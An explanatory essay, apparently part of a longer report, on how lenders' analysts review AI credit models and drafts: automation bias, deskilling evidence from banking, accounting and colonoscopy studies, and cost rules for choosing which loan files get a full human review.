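Errors of commission can be very common, even among experts. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Dratsch and others in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. The wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The paper also cites an experiment by Gaube and others in which bad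 advice reduced accuracy whether it was labeled as coming from a person or an AI system. A wrong draft from a junior colleague might therefore mislead an analyst too.

Other studies found less automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. The evidence of bias was much weaker or absent when experts did a task from their own job. The radiologists are a clear exception, but the pattern suggests that people check more carefully when they know the work and care about the result.

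Researchers know less about errors of omission because many experiments can't detect them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared American military cadets with the general public, could measure only errors of commission, since participants couldn't correct anything until they had seen a suggestion. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested clinicians with an AI system that withheld its uncertain predictions. Withholding them reduced the harm from automation bias but increased false negatives, the cases where a clinician misses a condition that is present. Some clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction as reassurance, and an analyst could do the same with a memo that contains no concern about customers.

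An analyst reviewing a draft is also more likely to question what it says than to notice what it omits. When she reads "the firm serves customers in retail, hospitality and healthcare", she asks whether that is true, but she is less likely to ask how much each customer buys. She can delete a false sentence in a few seconds, while researching and writing a missing section takes perhaps an hour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI system's help. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI.

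Analysts may also look for the wrong signs. AB magazine's *AI content review is crucial* argues that accountants' traditional reviews were designed to catch human errors, such as figures copied or added up wrongly. Reviewers often take clumsy writing or a wrong total in a junior's draft as a sign that the rest needs checking. A language model's draft may show neither, even when it leaves out something important.

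### Errors too rare to expect

Reviewers tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and it occurs when people search luggage X-rays for weapons, for example. If one file in 200 contains a serious error, an analyst has about a 60% chance of reviewing 100 files in a row that contain none. Each clean file gives her a little more reason to expect the next one to be clean. She may also have missed errors without finding out, since a loan usually takes months to go bad.

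Part of this is sound reasoning. Suppose an odd deposit is ten times as likely in a file that the model got wrong as in one it got right. If the model is wrong on one file in ten, the deposit raises the chance of an error to about 53%. If the model is wrong on one file in a hundred, the same deposit raises it only to about 9%, and the analyst is right to think the deposit probably has an innocent explanation.

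She should usually check it anyway. The insurance payment turned an apparent profit into an expected loss of $1,800 for the lender. A 9% chance of avoiding that loss is worth about $165, while 20 minutes of her time costs $20. After a hundred clean files, it is easier to make the mistake of thinking that a file isn't worth checking because it is probably fine.

### Why a more accurate model can get less scrutiny

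Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, built a mathematical model of how much effort a reviewer makes. In the model, a recruiter decides whether a job candidate is good or poor, but it applies equally to an analyst judging a borrower. An AI system gives each candidate a score s between 0 and 1. Good candidates tend to score high and poor ones low, and a number a describes how precise the scores are. At a = 1 they are worthless, and as a grows they become perfect. If a share p of all candidates are good, the chance that a candidate with score s is good is

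P = p × s^(a−1) ÷ [p × s^(a−1) + (1 − p) × (1 − s)^(a−1)]

The reviewer can follow the score, or make an effort that always reveals the right answer. A correct decision adds 1 to her utility, and the effort subtracts C. If she follows the score, her chance of being wrong is the smaller of P and 1 − P. She therefore makes the effort only when the score leaves enough doubt, which means P is between C and 1 − C.

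A more precise system moves P closer to 0 or 1, so she examines fewer files. The table shows this for an effort cost of 0.1 and equal numbers of good and poor candidates.

| Accuracy of the system alone | Files the reviewer doesn't examine | Errors in the joint decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 20% | 1.0% |
| 87.5% | 59% | 1.6% |
| 98.4% | 95% | 0.4% |

When the system's accuracy improves from 75% to 87.5%, joint errors rise by more than half because the reviewer examines fewer files. She used to examine four files in five and catch all the system's mistakes in them, but now she examines only two in five. When the system is nearly perfect, joint errors fall again because it makes few mistakes.

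The reviewer is acting rationally. Counting the effort she saves, she is better off with the 87.5% system, and so is her employer if it values that effort as she does. The problem arises when an error harms the employer much more than it harms her. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) makes the general point that a worker who bears the effort personally will delegate more to an AI system than the organisation would like. If an hour of checking costs a lender $60 and finding an error saves it $1,800, the lender wants her to check whenever the chance of an error is above one in thirty, so an analyst who stops checking once the chance falls to one in ten stops too early.

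The result assumes that reviewers who make an effort always find the right answer, but no analyst can know for certain whether a bakery will default. Dell'Acqua expects the same tension with fallible reviewers, though there is less reason for them to make an effort as the system becomes better than they are. The same assumption underlies the paper's result that reviewers who underrate the system make better decisions because they check more. That won't hold for an analyst who underrates a good scoring model and replaces its estimate with a worse one of her own.

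### The experiment with 181 recruiters

To test the model, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software job and chose whom to interview, based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Each recruiter earned an hourly wage plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

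The experiment randomly assigned recruiters to work with no AI system or with one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or almost always. Recruiters knew how accurate their system was. They judged four applications alone, then eight with the system, and learned after each whether they had been right. They then judged 32 more without feedback, and only these counted towards the results. Nineteen recruiters failed an attention check, which left 5,184 decisions from the other 162.

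The table's figure for each system is the average for recruiters without one plus the system's estimated effect. The score out of 10 combines each decision with the recruiter's stated confidence in it.

| System | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions | Score out of 10 | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 |
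| 85% accurate | 74% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 |
| Almost perfect | 85% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 |

The firmest result is that recruiters with the 75% system spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% system. Their decisions were correct only one percentage point more often, a difference that chance could easily explain. Their advantage on the score that included confidence was borderline statistically significant. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the weaker system's benefit.

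In his book *Co-Intelligence*, Mollick writes that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with none, but the tables in the underlying paper show that they made slightly better ones.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, instead concludes from the same numbers that the firm should remove people from a simple prediction task like this. Recruiters using the 85% system would have been right 85% of the time if they had always followed it, but their changes lowered accuracy to 74%. Collins also doubts that a repeat of the experiment would reproduce the difference in accuracy. The instructions described one system as performing "very well" and the other as performing "well", so this wording, rather than the accuracy figures, may have affected how recruiters behaved.

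The recruiters with the 85% system were still reviewing its recommendations, since they rejected about a quarter of them. The averages imply that in every 100 applications they corrected about 8 of the system's 15 mistakes but changed about 18 of its 85 correct answers. These figures are rough, and the same arithmetic implies that recruiters with the weaker system corrected about 24 of its 25 mistakes, which is hard to believe.

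Analysts will probably spend less time on each file if their lender tells them that the new model is excellent. The lender still has no good reason to buy a worse model to keep them attentive, because in the recruiting study the 85%-accurate system alone beat every group of recruiters except those with the near-perfect system, who matched it. But the recruiters' task differed from credit review. They had only the application and spent less than a minute on it, whereas an analyst can phone a borrower's customer. They also lost no more by choosing a poor candidate than by rejecting a good one, whereas a lender loses far more by approving a bad loan than by rejecting a good one.

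### Finance managers and auditors

The label a firm gives its software may also affect how closely people check its work. *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026) describes a registered experiment in which finance and HR managers reviewed documents containing planted errors. Managers in the same field saw the same drafts, but some were told that an AI tool had written them, others that a human employee had, and the rest that the author was "ALEX-3, an AI employee".

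Reports of the results differ. BCG, a consultancy that took part in the research, reports in *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) that when the AI was framed as an employee, managers found 18% fewer errors, took less responsibility for errors and assigned more of it to the AI. PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn’t Answer to Anyone* reports a 16% reduction compared with the "AI tool" label, and only among managers whose companies already list AI agents on their organisation charts. If managers normally found 50 of 100 planted errors, a 16% reduction would mean finding 42.

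If the effect is limited to that group, the evidence is weaker because it rests on fewer people. PYMNTS reports that nearly one company in four lists AI agents this way, and the same share of the roughly 1,200 managers in the experiment would be only about 100 people for each label. Still, a lender loses nothing by calling its drafting software a tool.

Auditors may also trust a tool because it looks advanced. Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* reports research in which auditors' conclusions depended partly on how sophisticated they thought a data tool was. The researchers attribute this to a halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality spreads to others. The effect disappeared when a supervisor expressed concern that auditors had been paying too little attention to signs of a misstatement. A credit manager could similarly warn about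 a specific kind of error, such as loans from relatives recorded as sales.

### Changing a sound recommendation

An analyst who agrees with the model on every file may worry that her manager will see no need for her. To make herself visible, she can cut the bakery's loan from $500,000 to $450,000 without a particular reason. At a PD of 4%, this reduces the lender's expected profit by $540, from $5,400 to $4,860. Doing the same on 100 such loans would cost the lender $54,000 in expected profit, and the loss would never show up in its default records.

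Feeling inadequate can have a similar effect. In an experiment described by Illinois CPA Society (2026), auditors wrote about either their strongest skills or their weakest, which for many were digital. They then assessed a discount rate that a client's management had proposed for valuing an asset. A valuation specialist told every auditor that the rate was aggressive, and the advice differed only in how much the specialist had relied on AI. According to Gies Business (2026), auditors who felt their skills were under threat defensively gave less weight to good advice if it was based on AI. In lending, an analyst who did this might accept the owner's flattering valuation of a building over a sound one from the lender's software.

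Professionals can also prefer their own judgment. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) reports an experiment with 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The bankers saw 12 pairs of applicants, one pair at a time, and chose which person in each pair to lend to. Each applicant had earlier received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and had decided how much to repay. The bankers earned more if they chose people who had repaid more.

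Most participants would have earned significantly more by following the AI system every time than they did with their own choices. Yet when the system graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. As a result, they earned no more with the system than without it. In interviews, participants said they added value by assessing an applicant's particular situation and "soft" qualities. They had little chance to do this in the experiment because they saw only six facts about each applicant, including age, income and an interview score.

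Even the recruiters with the almost perfect system overrode about 15% of its recommendations, and nearly all of those overrides were mistakes. The Chinese loan officers who showed signs of distrusting their AI system also tended to make worse adjustments. A lender that only tells analysts to be more critical could therefore replace missed errors with mistaken overrides.

### What a low override rate can hide

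An override rate doesn't show how carefully an analyst reviewed the files. Suppose two analysts each review 1,000 files and override the model on 10, a rate of 1%. One reads every file carefully and finds that the model is nearly always right. The other signs off on almost everything and changes 10 files to appear thorough.

A high override rate is not good evidence that analysts are judging independently of the model. Professionals in an experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues followed the AI system only weakly, but it still influenced them. They tended to favour women without it, but discriminated against women when given a version that strongly favoured men.

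The lender can tell the two analysts apart most directly by planting errors. It puts a known mistake in the drafts for some real files, such as a loan from the owner's sister recorded as sales. In other drafts it deletes something important, such as the sentence about the largest customer, because an analyst who catches wrong figures may still miss omissions. After the analyst signs, the lender restores the correct file before making a decision or contacting the borrower. It should tell analysts that it runs such tests, but not which files it uses.

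If the careful analyst finds 14 of 20 planted errors and her colleague finds 2, the difference is too large to be chance, though the careful analyst's true detection rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. Frequent planting also makes errors more common, so analysts will probably find a larger share of them than they would in ordinary work. The test may therefore overstate their usual detection rate, but they should also catch more real errors for as long as the lender keeps planting false ones.

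The lender should mix in some files that senior staff have checked thoroughly and found sound. An analyst who finds 18 of 20 planted errors but also changes 15 of 20 sound recommendations distrusts most recommendations, whether or not they are sound.

Records of review time are easy to collect but hard to interpret. An analyst who signs a 60-page file after 90 seconds can't have read it. If she spends four minutes on every file, simple or complicated, she may be following a routine rather than responding to the evidence. Even a long review may not have been careful, since she may have left the file open while she answered email. The lender can learn more by recording whether she opened the bank statements and the notes to the accounts before she signed.

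A blind second review can find errors that nobody planted. Another analyst assesses a random sample of files without seeing the model's output or the first analyst's decision. Suppose the first analyst overrode the model in two of 200 files, while the second analyst's assessments differ from the model's in 16. The first analyst may have missed a lot, or the second may be too cautious. A third person can check the documents in the disputed files to find the cause. If most of the disagreements come from a fact that the first analyst overlooked, such as a covenant or a mislabelled deposit, her low override rate was a sign of inattention. If they come from the second analyst's dislike of lending to a particular industry, the first was probably right to agree with the model.

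The second review of 200 files would cost $12,000, at an hour a file and $60 an hour. That is a small fraction of the $225,000 a lender loses on one bad approval of a loan the size of the bakery's. A consumer lender could use a smaller sample and rely more on planted errors, which software can insert at almost no cost.

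## What routine reliance does to an analyst's skill

An analyst who reviews the model's output lightly can miss an error in one file, and after years of working this way she may become less able to find errors even when she looks carefully. The evidence for this in lending is indirect. The closest study relied on interviews with loan staff about their skills and did not test those skills, the most detailed case history is of an accounting firm, and the best measurements are of doctors.

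### Four ways the skill could fade

Analysts who routinely rely on the model first lose practice. The bakery's analyst found the insurance payment because she had matched receipts to sales many times before, and this receipt looked wrong. An analyst who always starts from a finished draft practices reading drafts instead of matching receipts to sales. She may still know that the two should match, but be slow and clumsy when she has to match them herself.

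She also gets less feedback. Suppose she signs 100 loans that the model gave a PD of 4%, and nine default. She learns that the model's estimate was probably too low, but nothing about her own judgment, because she never wrote down which loans worried her. If she had marked 30 of the 100 as risky and seven of the nine defaults were among them, she would know that her worries had some predictive value. If only three were, she would have done about as well as picking 30 at random. Memory is a poor substitute for a written forecast, because after a default it is easy for her to believe she had doubts all along.

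An analyst who expects to follow the model has little reason to phone the borrower, so she collects less soft information. With each call she skips, she misses a few facts about one business. Over the years, she also has less to compare new borrowers against, and an owner's account of a bad winter is easier to judge for someone who has heard fifty such accounts.

Juniors may never acquire the skill. Many senior analysts learned by copying figures out of accounts and writing first drafts for a boss to correct, work that software now does. A junior whose first job is to review drafts has to judge work she has never done. The lender may not notice for a long time, because its seniors can still do that work. If two seniors leave a team of 20 each year and such juniors replace them, after five years half the team will never have built an assessment, even if the remaining seniors have forgotten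 nothing.

### What the model stops learning from people

The decline could also affect the model. A scoring model learns from repayment data, so it learns about borrowers it would refuse only when analysts overrule it. Suppose analysts approve 200 such borrowers with a PD of 10%, and only 10 default instead of the expected 20. The developers can then look for what those 200 had in common, which they couldn't do if analysts had agreed with every refusal.

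Systems that learn from people's ratings and writing are more exposed to the effects of routine reliance. Harding and Vasconcelos trained algorithms on the ratings that managers set after seeing a scorecard. If managers never change the scorecard's rating, an algorithm trained on their ratings will only reproduce the scorecard.

The same can happen to drafted memos. Suppose 900 of 1,000 memos written by analysts give the largest customer's share of sales, but only 600 of 1,000 signed drafts do. A language model trained on the signed drafts will learn to leave this figure out more often than analysts do. It will also learn any errors in drafts that analysts signed without checking.

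These effects follow from how such systems learn, but their size at real lenders is unknown. A lender can limit them by recording which judgments an analyst made before seeing the model's output, and keeping those separate from the rest when training the model's next version.

### Loan consultants who can't overrule the system

The nearest case in lending, though an extreme one, is a large German bank that Strich, Mayer and Fiedler (2021) studied in *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?* The bank's software once made recommendations that loan consultants could change or ignore, but a version launched in 2017 took over the decision on consumer loans of up to $100,000. Consultants now type the customer's details into fixed fields, with nowhere to enter anything else they know. They can't change the decision, but they have to explain it to the customer without knowing how the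 system reached it.

In 2019 the researchers interviewed 39 consultants, along with managers and staff of the software's supplier. Most of the experienced consultants felt the system had deskilled them, and some called themselves data entry assistants. The bank had also moved people from its service desk into the job after a short training course. One of these newer consultants said they sometimes had trouble explaining a refusal. Another liked asking the supplier questions by live chat because colleagues would not find out what they didn't know. A junior who does this also misses hearing how a senior colleague would judge the borrower.

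The interviews show how consultants felt about their skills, which may differ from what they could still do. The experienced consultants had lost status as well as work, which gave them a motive to describe the newcomers as helpless. The bank reported that defaults fell and profits rose after the change. It had blamed its earlier defaults partly on consultants' inconsistent judgment, so it may have lost little on small consumer loans by letting their skills decline. It would have more to lose on commercial loans, where it also planned to use such systems.

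Some consultants tried to change the system's decision by altering a customer's details. One described changing a customer's time in Germany from one year to two, which could turn a refusal into an approval. This is worse for the training data than simply agreeing with the system, because the customer's later repayments are then recorded under the wrong details. The supplier's former chief executive said the supplier could see when someone changed an entry after a refusal.

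In *‘Let Me Explain’*, Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić (2025) followed what appears to be the same bank until January 2025, together with a biotechnology company and a recruitment department. Experts who learned what their clients needed and adapted their explanations accordingly found clients more willing to accept an AI system's decisions. So staff can develop new skills after an AI system takes over the decision, but a consultant can become very good at explaining refusals without being able to tell whether they were right.

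### An accounting firm that lost its software

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes what happened when a northern European firm with nearly 1,000 employees removed an automated system. The firm had adopted the specialised software in 2008 to manage its clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. The software calculated depreciation, the yearly fall in an asset's value, under the different rules for accounts and tax returns, and kept track of the difference.

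In 2015 the firm's managers dropped the software so that everyone could use one central system. The new system couldn't do these calculations, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets. Some months later, clients and the tax agency asked about balance sheets that didn't match. Nobody had recorded the differences in depreciation. One accountant said that she and her colleagues hadn't known that the software did this, or that it needed doing. The firm had to call in the software supplier's consultants to correct the figures.

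The software had worked so well that the accountants stopped checking its reports before sending them to the tax agency. They rarely opened the feature that explained its calculations. The firm had made one accountant responsible for keeping the others' knowledge up to date, but outside courses were optional for the rest, and one recalled not paying attention during the internal ones. The responsible accountant disliked the decision to drop the software and left soon afterward. Two others had joined at about the time the software arrived and had never learned the finer rules as well as a more experienced colleague.

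The study is based on 25 interviews with 16 people, and nobody tested the accountants' skills before or after. The accountants wanted the automated functions back, which gave them a reason to stress how hard the work had become. A change of system can also cause people who know their work well to make errors. But the mismatched balance sheets were real, and the team leader and the head of the unit also described a loss of skill.

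Credit analysts do similar work in some respects, since they too read accounts and sign off on a machine's output. But accountants can look up the answers on depreciation in the tax rules, and the tax agency queried the mistakes within months. A credit analyst's mistake may take a year or more to show up as a default, and even then it may look like bad luck. Lenders also seldom switch off a working model, so they are more likely to discover that analysts have lost a skill when conditions change and the model becomes unreliable, as in the spring of 2020.

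### Doctors with the AI system switched off

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) measured doctors' performance directly in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of the doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

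In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies. The date of the examination determined whether the system was on. Among examinations done without it, the share that found an adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 in the three months before its introduction to 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. The plausible range for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

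Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which should reduce the number of adenomas, but more of them were men, which should increase it. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the season, a trend already under way or other differences between patients could still explain the result. The study had no comparison centres without the AI system.

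The doctors also found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before (0.063 compared with 0.062), so the fall didn't visibly affect the growths that matter most. But these growths are rare, so the study could easily have missed a modest decline.

Three months is a short time to forget a skill built over an average of 27 years. The doctors may instead have changed how they looked at the screen because they had got used to waiting for a marker. Similarly, an analyst might stop opening bank statements because the software flags odd deposits, and fail to start again when the software is down. A reminder might be enough to correct that habit, but an analyst who no longer knows what to look for would need retraining.

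Searching a bowel for growths is quite like searching a year of bank statements for a payment that doesn't belong. The study provides little guidance on how relying on AI affects an analyst's ability to tell whether the bakery's owner is telling the truth, because judging honesty is much less like searching for growths.

The Polish study suggests how a lender could overestimate the benefit of its model. Budzyń and colleagues cite 20 randomised trials in which AI assistance raised the detection rate by an average of 8.1 percentage points. Adding that to the Polish doctors' later unassisted rate of 22.4% gives 30.5%, only 2.1 points above their rate before they had the system. This sum is only an illustration, because it mixes different studies. But if a lender's analysts have got worse at working alone, switching the model off for a random sample of files will make it look more useful than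 it is. The lender should therefore measure how well its analysts work alone before it introduces the model.

### Learning from the model

An analyst might also get better by working with a good model. If she has always treated a nearly full overdraft as a disaster, but the model gives it moderate weight, she can learn to worry less about it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes a prospective trial set up to look for both learning and deskilling in doctors with different levels of experience.

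*AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) uses a mathematical model to work out when letting a person learn is worthwhile. In the model, an algorithm chooses which facts a person sees in each case, and the person makes the prediction. She weighs the facts according to her own beliefs about their importance, which may be wrong. Each time she uses a fact, her belief about its importance moves closer to the truth.

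Their numerical example concerns a doctor and three tests, but it works equally well for an analyst and three facts about a borrower. Suppose the true weights are 0.3 for use of the overdraft, 0.2 for late payments and 0.1 for recent applications for credit. The analyst uses 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15, so she greatly overreacts to the overdraft. If the facts are independent and measured on the same scale, her average squared error is the sum of two parts:

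error = (her weight − true weight)² for each fact she sees + (true weight)² for each fact she doesn't see

If the software shows the analyst everything, her error is 0.2525, nearly all of it from the overdraft. If it hides the overdraft, her error is 0.0925. For a single loan, the lender does better to hide the most informative fact in the file, because she misuses it. This no longer holds over several loans. The table assumes that she learns a fact's true weight after using it once.

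| Facts shown | Error on the first loan | Error on each later loan | Total over three loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.2525 | 0 | 0.2525 |
| Late payments and applications only | 0.0925 | 0.09 | 0.2725 |

By the third loan, the benefit of letting the analyst learn outweighs her early mistakes. If she learns more slowly, with each loan only halving the gap between her weights and the true ones, this happens by the fourth. Noti and colleagues prove that the algorithm should show more informative facts the faster people learn and the more weight its designers give to future decisions. Learning is also more valuable when it comes early, which is an argument for concentrating it on junior analysts.

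The paper assumes that people learn and doesn't test whether they do. It also has the person make a prediction in every case, which an analyst in light review doesn't do. Analysts also learn slowly from credit outcomes. To have a good chance of telling a 4% default rate from an 8% one, an analyst would need to see the outcomes of roughly 550 loans of each kind. She could learn the right weights much sooner from the model's explanations if they are accurate and she reads them, but the accountants had explanations available for seven years and hardly used them.

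### Practices that might keep the skill alive

Yuichi Mori, who worked on both colonoscopy studies, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". A lender that wants to protect its analysts' skills has to choose among plausible but mostly untested remedies.

One way to maintain analysts' skill is to have them assess some files without the model. The Polish study gives reason not to expect too much from this. In the months after the AI system arrived, the doctors still did 648 of 1,382 examinations (47%) without it, and if the study is right, their detection rate fell anyway. However, a doctor who misses an adenoma usually doesn't find out, whereas an analyst can finish her own assessment, then open the model's and check every difference against the documents.

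Having analysts assess some files without the model also lets the lender see whether their skill is declining, especially if the lender plants errors in some of them. If one analyst finds 14 of 20 planted errors one year and 8 of 20 the next, the drop could be chance, but a drop from 140 of 200 to 80 of 200 across ten analysts would be too large to plausibly be chance.

Written forecasts are the most direct way to address the lack of feedback. The analyst already enters her own PD in the override log before she sees the model's, so showing her the results a year later takes no extra work. It is not known whether analysts who review their forecasts this way keep more of their skill.

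Reviewing old loans could teach an analyst faster. The lender takes 20 loans that have ended, ten of which defaulted, removes everything dated after the lending decision, and asks her to rank them by risk. She learns the outcomes the same afternoon. She ranks the loans instead of estimating each one's probability of default because half of these borrowers defaulted, so her usual estimates would all be too low. The exercise can't teach her to question a borrower, because the files contain only the answers to questions somebody else thought to ask.

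The only evidence from lending on reviewing outcomes comes from the rule change at the Chinese lender that Chen and colleagues studied. The officers there may have become more careful without becoming more skilled.

Rotation would have helped the accounting firm, which lost much of its knowledge when one person left. A lender that moved borrowers between analysts would lose some soft information, but it can rotate tasks instead. Every analyst would then build some assessments from the documents and review drafts of other assessments. Junior analysts could spend most of their first year building assessments this way.

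The accounting firm also provides the best evidence that people can recover a lost skill. It made outside training compulsory, ran workshops on worked cases and had the accountants write their own manuals. By the middle of 2017, about two years after the firm decided to drop the software, their skills were clearly improving, according to Rinta-Kahila and colleagues. A lender whose model fails in a recession can't wait that long. Such a lender could hire experienced people from elsewhere, as the Chinese lender did after years of relying on AI alone, but only while other lenders are still training them.

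## Which files get a full review, and who answers for the decision

Practising without the model leaves an analyst less time for new applications, so a lender has to choose which files get a full review. In a full review, she works from the documents instead of the model's draft. The lender also has to decide how far she can change the outcome, how to pay her, and who is responsible if the loan isn't repaid.

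### What a review is worth

Leaving aside for a moment the sound recommendations that an analyst spoils, a lender should review a file when

chance of a model error × chance of catching it × cost of the error > cost of the review

A model error here means a recommendation the lender would have changed if it had known what a careful review can find, so a default caused only by bad luck doesn't count.

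If a check costs $60 per file and catches 80% of errors, and each error costs $5,000, the check breaks even when the model is wrong on 1.5% of files. At an error rate of 10%, the check is worth 0.1 × 0.8 × $5,000, or $400 per file. At 1%, it is worth $40, which is less than it costs.

Mistaken overrides raise the bar. The right-hand side of the rule becomes

cost of the review + chance that the model is right × chance of a mistaken override × cost of that override

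Suppose the analyst also changes 2% of the model's correct recommendations, and each of these mistakes costs $5,000 too. If the model's error rate is 10%, the analyst's mistakes cost an average of $90 a file, and the review still gains the lender $250. If the model's error rate is 1%, they cost $99, which brings the full cost of the review to $159 for a benefit of $40. The break-even error rate for the model is now 3.9%, and it would be 7.3% if the analyst changed 5% of correct recommendations.

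If analysts wrongly overturn 2% of the model's correct recommendations, even a free review loses money once the model's error rate is below 2.4%. At the rates implied by Dell'Acqua's experiment for recruiters with the 85%-accurate system, a free review would save money only if the system were wrong more than about 28% of the time.

The next table applies the rule to loans of different sizes, using the bakery's original margin and loss on default. The model gives each borrower a PD of 4%, but when it is wrong, the true PD is 10%. The review takes an hour and costs $60. The analyst catches 80% of errors and wrongly refuses 2% of sound borrowers.

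| Size of loan | Cost of a missed error | Cost of refusing a sound borrower | Error rate at which the review breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $90 | $54 | 84% |
| $50,000 | $900 | $540 | 9.7% |
| $500,000 | $9,000 | $5,400 | 2.3% |
| $5 million | $90,000 | $54,000 | 1.6% |

An hour's review of a $5,000 loan pays for itself only if the model is wrong roughly five times in six. On a $5 million loan, the break-even error rate is 1.6%, and it would fall only to 1.5% if the analyst's time were free. Better judgment would lower it much more, to about 0.5% if the analyst wrongly refused 0.5% of sound borrowers instead of 2%.

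A lender won't know these percentages exactly, but it can estimate them from planted errors, files already found sound and blind second reviews.

### Choosing the files

Large loans deserve more review because an error on them costs more, and so do unusual borrowers, because the model is more likely to be wrong about them. Contradictory signals in a file probably make the model more likely to err and the analyst more likely to catch the error.

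Opaque borrowers, such as private firms that publish nothing, are worth a review only if the analyst can get information the model didn't have. For example, two opaque firms might each want $500,000, each with a 10% chance of a model error. The first firm's suppliers and customers are in the same town, and after a few calls the analyst would catch 80% of errors. By the figures behind the table, reviewing that file would gain the lender about $560. The second firm trades abroad through companies she can't reach, and she would catch only 10%. Reviewing its file would lose about $70, so the lender would do better to ask for security or decline the loan.

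If more files pass the test than the analysts have time to review, the lender should start with those where review adds the most per hour of work.

Some lenders let the scoring system determine which files get a full review. In *Crediting Humans* (2025), Züger, Mahlow and colleagues examined how German banks decide on consumer loans of up to about one million euros. They held a discussion with 13 experts and then interviewed 19, ten of whom worked for lenders and the rest for bodies such as the credit bureau SCHUFA, the financial supervisor and debt advice services. The banks' systems show a green light for borrowers they recommend, red for those they don't, and yellow when the result is unclear. When the light is yellow, the loan officer contacts a risk analyst, who considers further criteria and can decide largely independently of the system.

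A yellow light is useful, but it appears only when the system detects its own uncertainty. One adviser described a man who had accepted a severance payment shortly before retirement. The payment would easily cover the ten months until his pension started, but the system recorded no income, and the adviser expected it to refuse such an applicant every time. In another case, the bank processed a home loan by hand for parents on parental leave because the standard route didn't fit them.

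Staff who deal with applicants therefore need a way to send a file for review whatever colour the light is. Applicants need one too, especially online. A banker told the researchers that online forms have no free-text field, so a customer with unusual circumstances has nowhere to explain them.

### Adding files at random

A lender's selection rules find only the kinds of error that somebody thought of, however carefully they are written, so finding many errors in the selected files doesn't show that the rules miss few. Suppose a lender selects 200 of 1,000 files and finds errors in 20 of them. It then reviews a random 100 of the other 800 and finds errors in three. That suggests about 24 of the 800 contain errors, more than the 20 found among the selected files.

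Three errors are too few for a precise estimate, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 68. But without the random files, the lender would have had no estimate. Reviewing them cost $6,000 at an hour each, and the lender can combine the results over several months to narrow the range.

Random selection also protects against changes that the people who wrote the rules didn't foresee. If electricity prices double, bakeries that look ordinary may become much riskier, and no rule written the year before will pick them out. Random selection makes the rules harder to evade, too. If only loans of $250,000 or more get a full review, a borrower with something to hide can ask for $240,000.

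Software should select the random files, because an analyst or manager who selects them may pick easy ones. The files should go into the ordinary queue without a label, because an analyst who knows that a file was chosen at random will expect to find nothing wrong with it.

### Authority to change the decision

Stein's loan officer in Little Rock had little reason to investigate borrowers when head office could ignore what he found. Züger and colleagues list the analyst's freedom to decide among the main influences on the quality of a review, particularly on whether she reassesses the file herself or follows the system's recommendation. They also warn that more freedom doesn't by itself improve decisions. One adviser described colleagues in a credit department who turned down a sound business because another firm in its industry had once defaulted.

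Lenders can limit how many overrides an analyst makes or how far each one moves a rating. A limit on the number makes her save overrides for the cases she is surest of, but in a recession, when the model is wrong more often, she may run out when she most needs them. A limit on size is more flexible. For example, she could move a rating by one grade on her own authority and need a second person's approval to move it further.

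Requiring a second approval stops some good overrides along with the bad ones. On the $500,000 loan in the table, suppose a second approver blocks 60% of the analyst's mistaken overrides and 20% of her correct ones. If the model is wrong on 3% of files, this raises the value of a review from about $50 to about $70 a file, before paying for the approver's time. If the model is wrong on 10% of files, it lowers the value from about $560 to about $480, because there are more good overrides to block. On these figures, a lender that has just found its model to be unreliable should loosen its control over overrides rather than tighten it.

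If only approvals against the model need a second signature, an analyst who is short of time will tend to refuse. A lender can reduce this bias by requiring the same written justification whether the analyst overrides the model to approve or to refuse.

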